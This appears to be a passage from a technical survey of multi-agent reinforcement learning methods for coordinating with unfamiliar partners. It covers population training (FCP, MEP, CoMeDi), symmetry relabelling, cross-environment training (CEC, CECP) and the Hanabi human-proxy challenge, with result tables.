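| Cross-play matrix | Conventions that differ between runs | Habits that all runs share |
| Held-out partners | Failures with the kinds of partner tested | Failures with kinds nobody included |
| Opponent trained to win | A weakness that others could exploit | Weaknesses that this opponent did not find |
| Search over starting positions | Situations that a policy handles badly | How often they occur, and failures with new teammates |
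| Removing an input from a finished policy | Reliance on that input | Whether another policy could manage without it |
| Training without an input | Tasks that agents can solve without it | Whether an existing policy relies on it |
| Information measures | Signs that agents use history or respond to others | What causes the pattern, and how agents treat strangers |
| Training again with a different critic | A possible misleading training signal | Problems that both critics share |

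Testing one change at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two things change together. Suppose a corridor robot has learned to swerve right unless an overhead camera shows its partner steering left. It can still pass its training partner if the camera is removed, because that partner always swerves right. It can also pass unfamiliar partners with the camera, which shows which way they are steering. It fails only when the camera is missing and the partner is unfamiliar. It then crashes half the time if unfamiliar partners are equally likely to swerve either way.

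## Which training methods make agents work with unfamiliar partners?

The standard remedy for agents that depend on familiar partners is to train them with many different ones. Developers first build a population $\mathcal{P}$ of partner policies and freeze them, so that they no longer learn. They then train a new agent to earn as much as possible with partners drawn from the population:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_j \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\,J(\pi, \pi_j)\,\big]$$

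Training an agent with a population of frozen partners produces a best response to that population, a method PSRO also uses against opponents. The agent has to do all the adjusting because frozen partners can't adapt to it, whereas the partners in LeRoy and Kolb's rotating training keep learning and can adjust to the agent.

### What the objective guarantees

Suppose the partners in deployment follow a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ instead of $\mathcal{P}$, and returns lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Then

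$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{Q}}[J] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{P}}[J] - R_{\max} \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{Q})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If none of the new partners belongs to the population, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

A stranger that closely resembles a member of the population is only slightly safer. If the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$ after every history, the return changes by at most $R_{\max}\mathcal{H}\epsilon$. In a game of 200 steps, a 1% difference already makes this bound useless. An agent may still do well with such a stranger, but only because its network happens to generalise.

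*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of ten levers and score 1 point if they match. Before the second round, each sees which lever the other pulled. The agent trained with five partners, each of which always pulled a different lever from the others. It matched its partner one time in five in the first round and every time in the second, for an average of 1.2 points.

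With ten partners, one for each lever, the agent averaged only 0.6 points, which means it earned nothing with the five unfamiliar ones. The distance between the two groups is ½ and the maximum return is 2, so the bound allowed a loss of 1 point. Copying the partner's last choice would have worked with all ten, but the agent had learned to copy only the five levers it had seen partners pull.

### Partners of different skill

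In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), a simple way to build a population of training partners. They trained 32 Overcooked agents in self-play from different random seeds, which can lead to different conventions. They also saved each agent at three points: before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. The 96 saved policies range in skill from beginner to expert, and the weaker ones require no extra training.

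Strouse and colleagues tested the best response with three kinds of partner it had not trained with. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across five kitchens, for FCP and three variants.

| Test partner | FCP | Only fully trained partners | Varied network designs | Varied designs, only fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
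| Self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

When FCP trained without the weaker partners, its score with the imitator fell by more than half, although the population still contained 32 seeds. Much of FCP's advantage therefore came from practice with unskilled partners. Varying the network design helped only when the weaker partners were missing. The untrained test agents were an easy case for FCP because it had trained with similar agents.

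In a study with 114 people, FCP agents scored higher than self-play agents, agents from a population that had learned together, and agents trained with a model that imitated human play (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred playing with the FCP agents. One reason may be that FCP agents used both pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favored one. But the model that imitated people had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, so the result doesn't show that FCP would beat an agent trained with plenty of human data.

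Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may need unrealistically large populations of training partners. If a game has ten independent conventions with two options each, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and 32 partners can cover at most about 3% of them. The agent would have to work out the other combinations from the individual conventions it has seen.

### When partners are rewarded for being different

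Other methods reward variety among training partners directly instead of leaving it to chance. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) adds a bonus for the entropy of the population's average policy, which measures how unpredictable a randomly chosen member's next action is. This bonus can be high even when all the members behave the same way. For example, two cooks who both choose at random between left and right have the same average policy as one who always goes left and one who always goes right, though only the second pair are different partners.

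Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, use a measure that subtracts each member's own randomness:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[H(\bar p_s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,j}\big[H(p_{j,s})\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $p_{j,s}$ is partner $j$'s action probabilities in state $s$, and $\bar p_s$ is the average of these probabilities over all partners. Across five kitchens, MEP's population scored 0.336, only slightly more than FCP's 0.309. In one kitchen, two of MEP's eight partners were almost identical.

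The most varied population, at 0.429, came from CoMeDi, which rewards incompatibility. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes it as minimising the cross-play reward between partners. In a simplified form, each new partner $\pi_k$ maximises

$$J(\pi_k, \pi_k) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k} J(\pi_k, \pi_j)$$

so it has to do well with a copy of itself and badly with the partners already in the population.

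This objective can favour sabotage. Suppose the first cook walks clockwise around the kitchen. A new cook that walks anticlockwise scores 100 with its copy and 30 with the first cook, because the two can only sometimes pass each other. With $\lambda = 1$, its objective is 70. A saboteur also walks clockwise, but it starts every game with an unusual step and blocks the serving counter if its partner doesn't make the same step. It scores 100 with its copy and 0 with the first cook, so its objective is 100, even though it adds no new way of cooking.

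CoMeDi discourages sabotage with mixed play, in which some training episodes begin with the new policy playing alongside an existing one and then continue with the new policy and its copy. The new policy earns a reward for what happens after the switch, so a saboteur that blocks the counter after a wrong opening step loses that reward. If the honest cook earns 90 in these episodes and the saboteur earns nothing, adding this reward raises the honest cook's score from 70 to 160 and leaves the saboteur's at 100. Mixed play works less well if a saboteur can repeat its unusual step later in the game and recognise its copy again.

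As Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) note in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, the Hanabi method ADVERSITY also aims to produce partners that follow different conventions but still play skilfully and reasonably.

### Relabelling partners to multiply their conventions

Hammond and colleagues create variety without training more partners. Their method, symmetry-breaking augmentation, uses the game's symmetries $\Phi$ to relabel what the agent sees and does:

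$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_j \sim \mathcal{P},\, \phi \sim \Phi}\big[\,J(\phi(\pi), \pi_j)\,\big]$$

Each training episode works as follows:

1. Draw a partner from the population and a relabelling $\phi$ from the list of symmetries.
2. Relabel each of the agent's observations with $\phi$ before it chooses an action.
3. Translate the chosen action back with $\phi^{-1}$ and carry it out in the game.
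4. Update the agent, but not the partner.

Relabelling makes it look to the agent as if the partner had a different convention. In the lever game, five partners now seemed to pull all ten levers, so the agent learned to match a partner on any of them. It scored 1.1 with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. Other-play applies the same relabellings to agents that are still learning, which discourages them from forming conventions. Here the partners are frozen and keep their conventions, so the agent has to cope with them.

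In Hanabi, shuffling the five colours can turn one partner into up to 120 different partners. Hammond and colleagues trained agents with partners from two self-play methods, SAD and independent Q-learning (IQL, where each player learns its own action values). They tested the agents with other partners from the same method as the training partners.

| Training partners | SAD | SAD, relabelled | IQL | IQL, relabelled |
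|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15 | 9.12 | 11.52 | 11.84 |
| 6 | 13.09 | 15.40 | 15.04 | 16.08 |
| All but 2 | 14.69 | 16.34 | 15.34 | 15.95 |

Relabelling helped, but less than adding different partners. Adding five more SAD partners raised the score by about 5 points, while relabelling a single partner raised it by about 1. The partners also differed in ways unrelated to colour. Relabelling made no significant difference (19.39 against 19.27) when the partners came from other-play, whose conventions hardly depend on colours.

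The agents improved partly by avoiding colour hints, which SAD and IQL partners might misunderstand. This also raised the SAD-trained agents' score with other-play partners from 15.69 to 17.72. But it significantly lowered their score with off-belief partners, which know the colour of about 65% of the cards they play and so rely on the colour hints that the agents had learned not to give.

Relabelling can also prepare an agent for partners who do not exist. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an agent that directs traffic and learns that drivers may stop at any colour. This is useful if the drivers' conventions are unknown, but wastes training if everyone stops at red.

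### Games where more partners made no difference

More varied training partners do not always improve performance. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents in four games. The members of each population learned together, unlike FCP's frozen partners. Larger populations showed more varied behavior in every game, but performance improved in only two.

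In Overcooked, agents from larger populations did significantly better when paired with agents from other populations (p = 0.008). In Capture the Flag, where two teams of two try to take each other's flag, ratings rose with population size, from 751 for a single agent to 936 for two, 1,123 for eight and 1,145 for sixteen. On this scale, which chess also uses, agents from the population of sixteen would take about 91% of the points against the single agent, but only about 53% against agents from the population of eight.

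Population size had no detectable effect in Traffic Navigation, where eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding, or in HarvestPatch, where six players share apples that stop growing back if they pick too many. In the traffic game, this may be because avoiding a collision takes much the same move whichever player is approaching. Both games had only five training runs per population size, which may have been too few to detect a small effect.

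McKee and colleagues point out that different actions can lead to the same result, so a population may look varied without giving an agent anything useful to learn. Their test partners also came from populations trained the same way, so the two negative results do not rule out that variety would help with people or with agents trained by another method.

### Changing the kitchen as well as the cook

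Agents can also learn to work with new partners by practising in many different environments. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained Overcooked agents entirely in self-play, but in a new kitchen every episode. With $m$ for the kitchen and $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of possible kitchens, the objective of this method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), is

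$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[\,J_m(\pi, \pi)\,\big]$$

CEC keeps the partner the same and varies the kitchen, whereas the population objective varies the partner. A habit such as always using the top pot fails in a kitchen whose only pot is at the bottom, so the agents have to learn something more general. The software could generate about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens.

CEC agents had higher average cross-play scores in the five standard kitchens than FCP and ordinary self-play agents, even though only the FCP and self-play agents had trained there. In 100 new kitchens, FCP and E3T both scored zero. E3T is a self-play method that makes one partner's actions partly random and trains a network to predict the partner. FCP and E3T had each practised in only one kitchen at a time, which makes their zeros less surprising.

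Eighty people then played with the agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. CEC scored higher than FCP (p < 0.001) but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. But people rated CEC easier to work with than E3T. It collided with them least often, and Jha and colleagues suggest that it lost some points by making way so readily. Training CEC for longer in a single kitchen improved its cross-play there but made it worse in new ones. McKee and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Capture the Flag, where agents trained on 100 maps did best on a familiar map and agents trained on 10,000 did best on new ones.

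Varying the environment does not remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues tested CEC in a game where two agents have to meet at one of two goals. It performed well with new goal positions, but its score fell when the partner was also new. A rule such as "meet at the goal further left" would explain this, because it works wherever the goals are but is arbitrary, so a new partner may not follow it.

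Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained self-play partners in many kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of six of them, and trained a best-response agent with these saved partners while also varying the kitchen. Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety without much success. Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), also trains the agent to predict the next state of the game from its memory and its own action. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent has to learn something about the partner to predict it. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

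In the game with two goals, CECP scored about twice as much as CEC when both the partner and the positions were new. In a study with 73 people in the same two Overcooked kitchens, CECP scored significantly higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and PACE, which rewards agents for identifying their partner. People also rated CECP more adaptable and less frustrating. But the study didn't include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the earlier study, so it doesn't show that CECP is the best method in these kitchens.

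CECP succeeded without an unusually varied set of partners. Its population scored 0.299 on Zhang and colleagues' measure of variety, slightly below FCP's and far below CoMeDi's. This comparison does not isolate the effect of partner variety, because CECP also trained in many kitchens and used the prediction task.

### Adjusting during the game

A finished policy can adapt without further training if it has memory, because its actions then depend on what the partner has done so far. Suppose a corridor robot repeatedly meets the same partner, who always swerves to one side, and the two sides are equally likely. A robot that always swerves right passes half of such partners and crashes into the other half every time. A robot that remembers the first meeting can match the partner from then on, so its average score over $T$ meetings is

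$$\frac{\tfrac12 + (T - 1)}{T} = 1 - \frac{1}{2T}$$

Over ten meetings, the robot avoids a crash 95% of the time on average. With only one meeting, adapting doesn't help, and the robot still crashes half the time. An agent that may meet a stranger only once needs a safe first move, such as slowing down.

Adaptation can also fail when both agents adapt. If two robots crash and each then switches sides, they crash again, and keep crashing. If each switched only half the time, they would have an even chance of passing at each new meeting. An agent trained only with frozen partners may never have practised this, because its partners never switched in response to a crash.

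Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of adaptation in CECP. From the agent's memory, a simple classifier could identify whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same test did not work with CEC. When CECP's partners were people, the classifier's estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported.

The agent also acted on this information in at least one situation. In Coordination Ring, it put an onion in the nearest available pot when its partner was skilled. With a weak partner, it was more likely to use the other pot, to make sure at least one soup got started. The kitchen looked the same in both cases, so the difference had to come from the agent's memory of earlier play. Zhang and colleagues caution that the memory captures the partner's general skill better than its specific intentions.

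Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a person by following their lead can lose points when that person has a poor strategy. Dizdarević and colleagues cite research in which agents trained for zero-shot coordination struggled to adapt to new partners, so an agent that scores well when it first meets a partner may not improve later.

### Avoiding conventions or learning them

Other-play and off-belief learning discourage arbitrary conventions. According to Hammond and colleagues, agents trained this way fail to coordinate with partners who use such conventions. An agent trained as a best response to a population can learn these conventions, but only if some member of the population uses them. Avoiding conventions conflicts with learning to work with partners who use them, because the same hint may have an agreed hidden meaning for one partner and only its literal meaning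 for another.

Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge tests both approaches with partners who have strong conventions. They collected 101,096 two-player Hanabi games from a website whose players share techniques called the H-group conventions. They trained networks to imitate these players, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for departing from human moves. The resulting "human proxies" stay on a server, so developers cannot train with them. Developers can use 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games to prepare their own agents.

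| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to an imitator, all games | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitator, released games only | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| FCP | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitator improved by self-play, released games only | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| IPPO self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
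| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitator alone, released games only | 2.12 | 3.31 |

With all the two-player games, the best response scored almost as high as the proxies did with each other (22.76). With the released games, it scored lower than off-belief learning, which used no human data. Learning the partners' conventions therefore gave an advantage only with a large amount of data from the same community.

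Off-belief learning avoids arbitrary codes, yet it scored within about 1.6 points of the best response trained on all the games. But level 4 still has some conventions, since each level learns to interpret the hints of the one before.

FCP did poorly even though its population contained 144 policies, made up of four checkpoints from each of 36 seeds. This fits Strouse and colleagues' warning about complex games, but the result comes from a single training run. Other-play's median score was 19, well above its mean of 13.91, which suggests that it often coordinated well but sometimes lost all its lives and scored zero.

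DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, received no special training for Hanabi. When its instructions included the conventions, its median two-player score was zero, so at least half its games ended in failure. Its mean was 9.91, so the remaining games must have averaged about 20 points or more. It had the highest three-player score of the agents limited to the released games, but by only 0.6 points. It played 100 games, while the other agents played 1,000, so this lead could easily be chance. The result is also weak evidence about newer language models.

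Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested their human proxies in games with people, although the proxies predicted the exact human move 63% of the time in two-player games and gave hints about as often as people did. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) did test Hanabi agents with people. Two agents trained with human data did better with a range of unfamiliar players than human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. When the partner was another expert, however, the human experts did clearly better than the agents. The groups were small and the uncertainty was large, but the experts' lead is what one would expect if experts share conventions that the agents had not fully learned.

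Developers can also build simulated partners from general knowledge of people, without recording how they play a particular game. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives simulated partners human limits on perception and movement, in a task that neither player can complete alone. Agents trained with these partners matched the strongest alternatives in cross-play. Their performance did not drop when the test partners came from a different procedure, while FCP and another population method got worse. The simulated partners behaved broadly like real players but varied less. A study with people is planned, but it is not yet known whether the agents' advantage carries over to human partners.
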